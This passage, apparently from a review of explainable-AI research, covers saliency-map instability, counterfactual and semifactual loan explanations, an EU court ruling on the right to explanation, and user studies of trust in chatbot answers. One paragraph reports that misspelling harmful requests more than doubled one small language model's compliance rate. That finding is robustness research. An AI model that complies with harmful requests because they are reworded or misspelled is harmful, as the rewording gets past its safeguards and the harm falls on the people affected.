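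People with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may explain part of their gain over people without one. Practice is unlikely to explain the difference between the two chatbots, since their users spent similar amounts of time on average (15.7 and 16.2 minutes). People took the test straight after the conversation, so the study didn't measure how long the improvement lasts. Even with the fuller chatbot, people drew unsupported conclusions in more than a third of cases.

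### When the map changes but the answer does not

A small input change can completely change a saliency map without changing the model's answer. Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017, and researchers have since developed other attacks on explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, shows a photograph that a classifier labels "dog" both before and after an invisible change, but with very different maps. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack that needs no access to the model's internals. Attackers search for these changes deliberately, so the attacks do not show how often a map would change if someone brightened the photograph.

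An unstable map like this can mislead someone who uses it to check a model, but it can still be correct. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two inputs. When the inputs are 1.00 and 0.99, a very small change affects the score only if it is made to the first input, so a gradient map highlights that input. When the inputs are 0.99 and 1.00, the map highlights the second. The score is 1.00 in both cases, and both maps are correct. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that a ReLU network can have many such switches between a picture and its adversarial copy.

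In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to the usual stability tests. These tests largely ignore differences in the model's output, so they can attribute a weakness of the network to the explanation method. The paper proposes a new definition of similar inputs and a measure meant to isolate the explanation method's faults.

Averaging the maps from several methods makes an attack harder. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker changed the map from one method, but an average of the maps from three other methods was more resistant. However, if the network responds differently after a small change to the input, a steadier map may hide that from the user.

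### Can explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

People can also accept a wrong answer because the explanation makes it look reasonable. In several studies in Müller's review, saliency maps led people to agree with wrong predictions. In one, medical experts saw signs of disease in normal images. The evidence is less clear for the written explanations that accompany language models' answers.

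In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most could not solve themselves. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its final answer.

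| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Reasoning traces widened it as much as arguments for and against did. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by 3.8 points. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3%. The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and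 that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support such a sharp contrast.

The differences are also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven points, even before accounting for each person giving several judgements. The 7.3-point advantage of showing arguments for and against, compared with giving no explanation, could therefore be due to chance.

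The study does show that finding an explanation helpful is a poor sign that the answer is right. When people said a reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers but judged only 56% of them correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly.

There is little direct evidence on whether people trust stable explanations more. The studies in Müller's review most often varied the explanation method, the model's accuracy and the type of image, rather than a map's stability under small input changes. The closest evidence is a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise. In it, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Making explanations look more consistent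 could therefore remove a useful warning.

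## Does telling people what would have changed the result explain the sensitivity?

Applicant A, whom the invented lender refused, probably wants to know what would have got the loan approved. The lender could reply, "If you had earned 250 euros more, we would have approved your loan." This is a counterfactual explanation. It states a change to the input that would have led to a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people such explanations after any automated decision, favourable or not. People can use them without understanding the model.

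A's score was 0.02 below the threshold. Each 10,000 euros of income adds 0.8 to the score, so A was short by 0.02/0.8 of 10,000 euros, or 250 euros. By the same calculation, about 167 euros less debt or 24 more days at the address would also have been enough.

The lender could tell applicant B, "Even if you had earned 20,000 euros less, we would still have approved your loan." This is a semifactual explanation, a statement that the result would have been the same if the input had differed in a given way. B's score would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.9, still above the threshold.

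The two statements show how close each decision was without mentioning a score. A missed approval by 250 euros, while B had at least 20,000 euros to spare. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) explains that most semifactual algorithms search for the largest change to a single input that leaves the result the same. For B's income, that is a drop of 31,250 euros, which puts B exactly on the decision boundary.

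However, people can't safely combine semifactuals. The lender would still have approved B with either 20,000 euros less income or 10,000 euros more debt. With both changes, B's score would have been −0.3 and the lender would have refused.

Neither kind of statement explains why a decision was close. Suppose the other lender's steep score rises evenly from −2.5 at 39,000 euros to +2.5 at 39,500, crossing the threshold at 39,250. That lender would also tell its applicant "250 euros more", even though its decision was close because the score is steep, while A's was close because A was just below the cut-off.

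### Searching for the nearest change

Training a model means holding the examples fixed and adjusting the weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input:

minimise over x′: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the model's score for it, y′ the desired score, and d the distance between the two inputs. The software raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. In a neural network, the search can get stuck at an altered input that is not the closest one to the original, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

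Which change is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is 10,000 euros for income, 5,000 euros for debt and two years for time at the address. Then 250 euros of income counts as 0.025, while 167 euros of debt and 24 days at the address each count as 0.033, so the income change is nearest. If debts varied twice as much, the debt change would be nearest. Adding the changes without squaring them also tends to favour altering few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

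A poor choice of distance can lead to impossible values. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but a search using ordinary squared distance gave it values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search produced grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Adjusting the distance for how much each input varied kept the grades realistic.

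The search also changed black students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that keeps race the same does not show that race had no effect, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, asked how the company had reached its assessment. The company replied that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good.

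An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The ruling did not specify what the company had to disclose, so CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce it. That court's expert wanted the company to hand over the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

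On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Eight years earlier, Wachter and colleagues had written that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation.

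The judges added that, for profiling of this kind, telling a person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result could be sufficient, but they left that decision to the Vienna court. A counterfactual explanation gives this information, and a semifactual arguably does too. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court wrote more generally that this approach "could in particular be appropriate" to meet the law's requirements. The judgment does not settle how many variations a company must describe, who chooses them, or whether the person must be able to make the change.

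The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company must show such material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not set a general rule that excludes access.

Counterfactuals can reveal a secret formula. A's three counterfactuals each change one input (income, debt or time at the address), and each gives one point on the lender's decision boundary. When the score is a weighted sum, the boundary is a flat plane, which three points are enough to determine. Anyone who knew A's details and the type of formula could therefore reconstruct the whole decision rule, apart from rounding errors. The same three statements would reveal far less about a neural network, because its boundary is curved.

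### Why the same search can produce an adversarial example

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactual explanations with almost the same formula that Szegedy and colleagues had used to make image networks mislabel photographs. They acknowledged this and called such an altered picture, known as an adversarial example, "a counterfactual by a different name". But telling people what change in income would have altered a decision helps them understand it, and seeing an adversarial example usually baffles them.

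Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two kinds of search mathematically. They assumed that the score is a weighted sum, at least near the input. With suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' method then makes exactly the same change as DeepFool, a well-known attack on classifiers:

change = (missing score ÷ squared length of the gradient) × gradient

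For A, this is a small combined change in income, debt and time at the address. The length of that change is A's margin. An attacker and an adviser would both find the same change. With other settings, the changes they find can differ, but Pawelczyk and colleagues proved a limit on how much. The limit is lower for inputs close to the threshold, where small changes matter most.

Wachter and colleagues offered two reasons why adversarial pictures don't explain anything. Attacks usually spread tiny changes over many pixels, and the resulting pictures would not occur in reality. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Other researchers have fooled networks by visibly changing a single pixel, and that change still explains nothing. Adversarial pictures have also continued to fool networks after researchers printed them out and photographed them with cheap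 cameras, so they can occur in the world. The experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues also count against the second reason, because counterfactuals and adversarial examples were more alike when both searches were limited to realistic inputs.

Browne and Swift answer that the inputs differ in meaning. People know what income is and can judge whether it is a fair basis for a loan. Even "if you had been white" explains something, because it gives the applicant grounds to reject the decision. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. They argue that to explain an image network this way, researchers would have to find meaningful quantities inside it, such as a unit that responds to whiskers, and describe changes to those.

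Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead distinguishes the two by correctness and closeness. Both change the result, but an adversarial example also has to make the model wrong. It doesn't have to be as close to the original input as possible, which a counterfactual should be. Freiesleben imagines a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The number of pets is meaningful, so Browne and Swift's account doesn't explain why this looks like a trick. Freiesleben's does, because nothing about the applicant has changed and the new decision has no better basis than the old one.

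But Freiesleben's test is hard to apply to an honest change. Nobody knows whether A would repay the loan if A earned 250 euros more, so nobody can say whether approval would be an error. Browne and Swift note that a decision about a loan or bail, unlike a picture of a tennis ball, has no correct answer independent of the model to compare with.

The two accounts work better together. A counterfactual about income helps explain a decision because a person understands the change and can see why it might justify a different result. The smallest edit to a photograph that changes the output usually meets neither condition. It alters thousands of values that mean nothing individually, and the picture still shows the same thing, so the edit exposes a fault in the network without giving a reason for its answer. Pixel changes can still help explain what a network looks for. Freiesleben shows an altered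 handwritten digit in which the changed pixels form a visible stroke at the lower left, the part that distinguishes a 6 from a 5.

Counterfactuals could work for text because words have meaning, but they rely on the same input always giving the same result. If a chatbot's advice varies between runs, we can truthfully say only that a different wording would have made a certain answer more likely.

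### Do people understand the model better, or only feel that they do?

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested counterfactuals on 127 people using an invented app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Participants predicted the app's verdict in 40 cases and saw the correct verdict after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the verdict. Everyone then predicted 40 new verdicts without help. The table gives accuracy over both phases and the average totals on two rating scales.

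| Shown with the verdict | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Nothing more | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved people's predictions by 4.6 percentage points compared with the app's verdict alone, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. They also improved predictions more than causal explanations did, but that difference was not statistically significant. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations and trusted the app more, but neither rating was reliably higher than with the verdict alone.

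Studies disagree about how people's understanding of a model relates to how they feel about it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably increase their confidence or trust. Warren and colleagues describe the opposite result for an app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw explanations based on contrasting rules thought they understood the app better, but they predicted its advice no better and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people consistently rate their own understanding lower once they have to apply it.

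Reviewing this research in *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) concludes that counterfactuals help people predict a system's decisions better than no explanation does, but no better than causal explanations do. People still tend to rate counterfactuals as more helpful.

Predicting a verdict and knowing how easily it would change are also different skills. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were slower and less accurate at judging whether a changed input would alter a recommendation than at predicting the recommendation itself. In another, people were worse at naming a change that would alter the outcome than at predicting the outcome. Understanding sensitivity requires judging and naming such changes, and the driving study tested neither skill.

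The driving study also gives a reason to doubt that counterfactuals about amounts teach people much. Between the two phases, participants got better at using the driver's sex and whether the driver's stomach was full or empty. They did not get better at using alcohol units, body weight or drinking time, whichever explanation they had seen. Income and debt are amounts too, so counterfactuals about small changes in them may also teach people little.

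Counterfactuals can also persuade people. Byrne describes experiments in which participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. When an AI system recommended the option participants had not chosen, between a fifth and a quarter of them switched. When it added that outcomes in past cases would have been worse with the participant's choice, between a third and nearly half switched. A causal explanation had no such effect. The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so the extra switching does not show that participants had understood something they had missed.

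### Preferences for semifactuals

User studies of semifactuals have mostly measured what people like. Aryal and Keane knew of only one earlier test of semifactuals for AI decisions, by Kenny and Huang. Their test supported the idea that semifactuals are more useful after a good outcome and counterfactuals after a bad one.

In an experiment by Aryal and Keane, 15 people compared two versions of the same semifactual about a loan. The shorter version took the form "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful", and the longer one added a reason, such as a fair credit score. Participants chose the longer version as more useful 69% of the time when the loan had been approved and 80% when it had been refused. In a second experiment, 15 other people preferred, by similar margins, semifactuals that described a larger change. Each percentage comes from 240 choices, but only 15 people made them,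 so it is less certain than the number of choices suggests. Neither experiment tested whether anyone understood the model better.

Psychologists have found that "even if" statements make a factor seem less important as a cause. If B hears that 20,000 euros less income would have made no difference, B might wrongly conclude that the lender hardly looks at income. Income contributes 4.8 points to B's score, and the lender would have refused B without those points. Adding that B has little debt and a steady address could strengthen that impression, even though it is true.

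### Choosing which true statement to give

The lender can truthfully tell A to earn 250 euros more, owe 167 euros less or wait 24 days. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, objects to presenting one of several equally good explanations as the correct one, and warns that relying on such choices can create a moral hazard. For example, a lender that would rather not discuss why it penalises people who have recently moved can mention only income.

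Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which makes such selection harder. But each extra counterfactual makes the message longer and, as A's case shows, can reveal more of the model.

A company could also manipulate the search. With a neural network, the change that the search finds can depend on where the search starts. The company could choose starting points that lead to easy changes for one group of applicants and only hard ones for another, even if easy changes existed for both. Every statement given to an applicant would still be true, so checking the statements one by one would not expose the bias. An auditor would have to run a separate search on the model to find it.

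Some counterfactuals are useless because they require changes nobody can make, such as a different race or a younger age. Other changes are possible but cause further changes. If A has to move house for a better-paid job, A's time at the current address falls to zero, and A then needs 1,000 euros more income instead of 250.

A counterfactual is also an unreliable basis for planning, because the nearest change takes a person only just across the boundary. Suppose A earns the extra 250 euros, but the lender has meanwhile retrained its model and the constant in the formula has moved from −2.0 to −2.05. A would now need 875 euros more than the original income, so the lender would refuse the application again. The original statement was true of the old model, but A probably took it as a promise that the extra 250 euros would be enough.

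A counterfactual also does not show what would lower someone's actual risk. Hancox-Li describes work by Dong and Rudin on models that predict reoffending almost equally well from the same data. The more these models relied on race, the less they relied on criminal history. Two such models could give a defendant different counterfactuals, and we could not tell from the models' accuracy which counterfactual reflected the real causes of reoffending.

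### Counting the changes a person could make

Responsiveness verification, the method Cheon and colleagues used on the records of New York defendants, looks at many possible changes instead of one. The person running the test first specifies what could change, in which direction and with what side effects. Software then generates variations that obey these rules, runs the model on each, and calculates

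responsiveness = variations that give the desired result ÷ all variations tested

Suppose A could earn up to 2,000 euros more and pay off up to 2,000 euros of debt, in any combination. More than 99% of these variations would lead to approval. The lender could truthfully tell another applicant, C, whose score is −0.5, that 6,250 euros more income would have been enough. This counterfactual makes approval sound possible, but if C has the same options as A, they can add at most 0.4 to the score, so C's responsiveness is zero.

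Testing a random sample of changes can show that few would alter the result, but it can't prove that none would. If none of 299 random variations alters the result, we can conclude with 95% confidence, using Cheon and colleagues' formula, that fewer than one in a hundred would. They checked the method on German credit data, where they could calculate the true figures by trying every variation. With only 30 variations per person and a threshold of one in ten, the test detected 88% of the unresponsive predictions and almost never wrongly flagged any others.

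Responsiveness doesn't measure a person's chance of success, because by default the method treats all feasible variations as equally likely, even though paying off 100 euros of debt is much easier than paying off 2,000. The result also depends on the rules about what can change. In a test on software that detects automated Twitter accounts, no account appeared able to escape detection by altering its profile or behaviour under simplified rules, but under more accurate rules 57.1% of the predictions were open to such manipulation. Cheon and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test with several plausible sets of rules.

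The method depends on inputs that mean something to people, so it doesn't solve the problem with pixels, but it can handle text if the variations are whole rewritten requests. Cheon and colleagues measured how often four small language models complied with harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B looked safest, complying with 22.7% of the requests as written, compared with 27.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the requests contained misspellings, OLMo's rate rose to 54.4%, while Llama's fell to 25.8%.

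## Does it help people to change the input themselves or to see several answers?

A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant a change that someone else chose. Applicant A could learn more from an online form that shows the invented lender's decision for any income, debt and time at the address. By trying different values, A would find several ways to get approved, including combinations of smaller changes. With a language model, it is harder to know which changes to try. Software can instead show several answers side by side, so that people see how much the answers vary.

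### Changing an applicant's details

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested such a form on 199 people recruited online. A model sorted applicants to an American graduate school into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", using details such as test scores and grades. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision, while others could only browse a fixed set of profiles. Half of the forms also had a bar chart showing how the details added up to the decision.

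The researchers tested people's understanding of the model with a quiz on which details caused a decision and how changes to the details would alter it. People who could change the details themselves scored higher and felt they understood more. People who saw the bar chart also scored higher, but didn't feel they understood more. Changing the details took more time, and neither feature affected how much people trusted the decisions.

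This is good evidence that non-experts can learn from altering an input, but the model was easy to explore. It was a weighted sum, like the lender's, so what people learned from one applicant applied to all the others. With a neural network, people may learn little about one case from exploring another.

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google tool of the same name that works with many kinds of model, including neural networks. A user selects a case, edits its values and runs the model again, without writing code for each test. The tool also shows the closest case in the data that received a different prediction, and highlights the differences. Because that case is a real record, it avoids impossible values such as the negative grade averages that Wachter and colleagues' search produced.

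Wexler and colleagues originally intended the tool for journalists and activists as well. But it requires a trained model and a dataset, so its users turned out to be mostly computer science students, data scientists and others with some machine learning experience. A refused loan applicant has no copy of the lender's model, and the lender has a reason not to provide unlimited access to it, since the results could reveal its formula.

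### Doctors who edited heartbeats

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested an input editor with 11 physicians and three medical students. The model was a neural network that classified single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram as normal or as one of three irregular types. It was right 98.3% of the time overall, but 89% of the beats were normal, and on the two rarest types it was right only about 70% of the time.

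Each participant used three displays, with 12 heartbeats in each, four of which the network had misclassified. The first display gave the prediction and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the beat that mattered most, much as a saliency map does for a picture. The second showed the 50 training examples that the network represented most similarly to the beat, with their labels. The third added an editor for stretching, compressing, amplifying or dampening all or part of the beat. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction.

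| Display | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts | 64% | 73% |
| Similar past heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar past heartbeats and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the highlighted parts, participants agreed with the network more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Half of them leaned towards the correct answer at first, then found reasons to accept the network's wrong one. With similar heartbeats, they could check whether the examples resembled the beat in front of them.

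The editor made no measurable difference to these rates. But with only 14 people, the study could have missed a true effect of 15 percentage points in either direction. Participants always used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may also have influenced the result.

Six participants made several slight edits to see whether the prediction would hold, and they trusted it more when it did. One student, whose normal beat stayed normal, said "I feel good with the machine". Another saw a beat "switch so quickly" from irregular to normal and began to doubt whether the network could tell those two types apart. That is a sensible conclusion about sensitivity because it is limited to those two types. The first student's confidence is riskier, since a wrong prediction can be just as stable as a correct one.

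Ten participants used the editor to test a specific idea. One doctor suspected that the network had called a beat "ventricular" because it was narrow. The doctor stretched the beat, saw the result shift towards normal, and became more confident that the beat was ventricular. The edit confirmed the doctor's guess about the network, but it could not show that the network was right. Suresh and colleagues describe narrowness as a sign of a different type of beat, and another doctor in the study said that ventricular beats have a broad spike.

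Five participants made edits whose effects they could not explain. Typically, a change that should have made a beat look more irregular moved the prediction towards normal. The network had been trained on few examples of the rare types, which probably explains this. The participants then relied on the network less, which was reasonable given its accuracy on those types.

Participants rarely used the editor when the similar heartbeats all had the same label, because they saw no need to check. The medical students often did not know what to try. Participants would therefore probably not have tested a wrong prediction that looked reliable.

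### What a few changes can miss

Suppose someone tries five random changes and gets the same result each time. The formula that Cheon and colleagues use to test responsiveness gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such changes would alter the result. Five edits chosen by an expert may be more informative than five random ones, but they can still leave out whole kinds of change.

Worst-case changes are practically impossible to find by hand. Someone could add noise to a photograph for hours without fooling an ordinary image classifier. A public demonstration with sliders only for noise and brightness would therefore make the classifier seem much more robust than it is. Showing the worst case requires software that searches for it.

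AdvEx, an interactive teaching display, does this search for the user. Before designing it, You, Tse and Zhao (2023, *Panda or not Panda?*) interviewed three people who had studied adversarial examples and three who taught the subject. A slider sets the size limit, up to 0.03 of the pixel range (just under 8/255), and the display shows how Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack affects a collection of small photographs. Bars show accuracy falling, and coloured dots, one for each picture, move and change colour as the labels change. Clicking a dot shows the original picture, the change, the altered picture and the network's confidence in each category. Users can also compare two networks, such as an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one.

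The evaluation measured learning in 12 university participants who knew some machine learning but little or nothing about adversarial examples. They took a quiz, spent up to 30 minutes with AdvEx and then took a longer quiz. The analysis excluded two people who had scored below 50% on basic machine-learning questions. For the other ten, the average score on the material that AdvEx teaches rose from 50% to 93%.

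The study had no comparison group, and AdvEx includes a tutorial and explanatory text. The result therefore shows that people learned from AdvEx as a whole, but not that moving a slider taught them more than reading would have. Five of the 15 questions on this material had also appeared in the first quiz, so participants may have already known what to look for.

You and colleagues argue that AdvEx also works for people without basic knowledge of machine learning, because the improvement remained significant when they included the two excluded participants. The published averages imply that these two improved only from 60% to 73%, a much smaller gain than the others made, though two people are too few to settle the question.

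The choice of picture also affects what people learn from a demonstration. An earlier tool, Adversarial-Playground, shows an altered handwritten digit next to the original. As You and colleagues point out, the changes are easy to see on a black-and-white digit, so learners may think they could spot an adversarial example themselves.

### Two answers or three

Chatbots usually show one answer, which hides the variation between runs. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of showing several. They gave 252 people one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. ChatGPT wrote the passages, and the researchers edited them so that they differed only in controlled ways. Participants then answered three reading questions.

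People whose passages disagreed rated the AI's ability slightly lower, by 0.16 standard deviations, and scored slightly higher on the reading questions, by 0.13. The improvement in reading was clearest with two passages, at 0.11 standard deviations, and was not reliable with three. Some participants said the disagreement made them stop and think. With three passages, some seem to have simply followed the majority.

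The average reading scores were about the same whether or not the passages disagreed. The benefit appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct and which came first. One of the three questions asked which country had the most laureates, so a higher score partly reflects choosing the right passage. Disagreement made no difference on a detail that was the same in every passage. The experiment also covered only one topic, so it is weak evidence that showing exactly two answers helps in general.

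Passages that agreed on the wrong country were very persuasive. Among people who had named the right country beforehand, all seven who read two wrong passages changed their answer, as did eight of the nine who read three. When two of three passages were wrong and one was right, 11 of 16 changed, so the correct passage seems to have protected only some people.

### Using agreement as a check

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) asked 19 participants, nearly all university students, to consider one question each. Each participant saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten in which matching colours marked similar sentences. The number of answers had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the model, how human it seemed or how hard they found the task. With so few participants,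 the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In interviews, several participants said they used agreement among the answers as a check. One asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, always got the same main answer, and said "I wouldn't even check Google". People interpreted disagreement in different ways. A participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied answers about who invented the light bulb showed how knowledgeable the model was. A third, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted the model more because some answers were bound to be agreeable.

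Treating different answers as a range of options makes sense for advice, where several suggestions can be good at once, but the logic puzzle has only one correct answer. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers displayed in the study began by naming Keira, though some then contradicted themselves, so anyone who followed the majority would have been wrong.

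### How much is agreement worth?

Agreement is strong evidence only if the answers tend to be wrong on different questions. Suppose three advisers answer yes/no questions and each is right 70% of the time. When all three agree, they are right 93% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Ten answers from one language model come from the same weights and training data, so they are likely to share many mistakes.

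*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied advice from separate models. In the main part of the experiment, 260 people in Japan judged 50 cases each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted a second date. After giving a first answer, they saw predictions from one, three or five AI advisers, each with a short explanation, and could change their answer. Every adviser was a simple decision tree that was right in 70% of cases.

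People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating (68% compared with 64%), but the difference on reoffending was not significant. Five advisers brought no significant improvement over one. Some of the gain from three may come from better advice, because the majority of three different models can be more accurate than any one of them.

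The table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer when they had three advisers and their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two of three agreed and were right | Two of three agreed and were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
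| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

One dissenting adviser made people much less likely to follow the majority, but the effect was almost the same whether the majority was right or wrong. People therefore responded to how much the advisers agreed without getting much better at recognising bad advice. When five advisers split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that the near-even split confused them.

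*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model's advice was split by type of input. The model was right 75% of the time. Changing the display affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they could tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Showing a model's second choice has the same weakness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right. On the 76 questions where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

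### Contradictions within one answer

People can also notice inconsistency within a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched Theta's.

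| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell the two apart.

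Sources mostly help people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to open sources.

People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. The contradictions occurred in the explanations for just three of the 12 questions. The researchers did not assign them at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

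In all three cases, the contradiction also revealed the correct answer. One explanation included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs, so a reader could answer from the figures. Two separate chatbot answers that name different countries don't reveal which is correct, so this result does not show that disagreement between answers would work as well.

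### Asking the same question in different words

Most of these displays show how answers vary when the same prompt is run repeatedly. Swoopes and colleagues displayed ten answers to the same prompt, and Lee and colleagues got their conflicting passages by sending ChatGPT the same question repeatedly. Neither shows whether the answer depends on how the user phrased the question. Someone who sees ten matching answers may wrongly conclude that the wording does not matter.

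A more direct display would reword the user's question several times and show whether the answer holds. Published tests of such a display with members of the public are hard to find. *Helping the Helper* (2026) used a language model to reword older adults' questions about technology, but to make them clearer, not to check whether the answers were stable. The 48 people who evaluated the questions said they understood 93.7% of the reworded versions and 65.8% of the originals.

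Asking a chatbot follow-up questions may reassure people more than it corrects them. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT's help. They then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts that asked for sources, requested a different explanation or told ChatGPT it was wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases and changed from wrong to right in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

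A rewording display would also have to separate the effect of wording from chance. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, whatever the wording. If the software runs two wordings once each, the answers will differ half the time. If it runs each wording three times, there is only about a 3% chance that one wording will get the same answer all three times and the other will get the opposite answer all three times. This takes six answers instead of one. Software could group answers that mean the same thing so that people don't have to read them all, but it would also have to check that the rewordings kept the meaning of the question.

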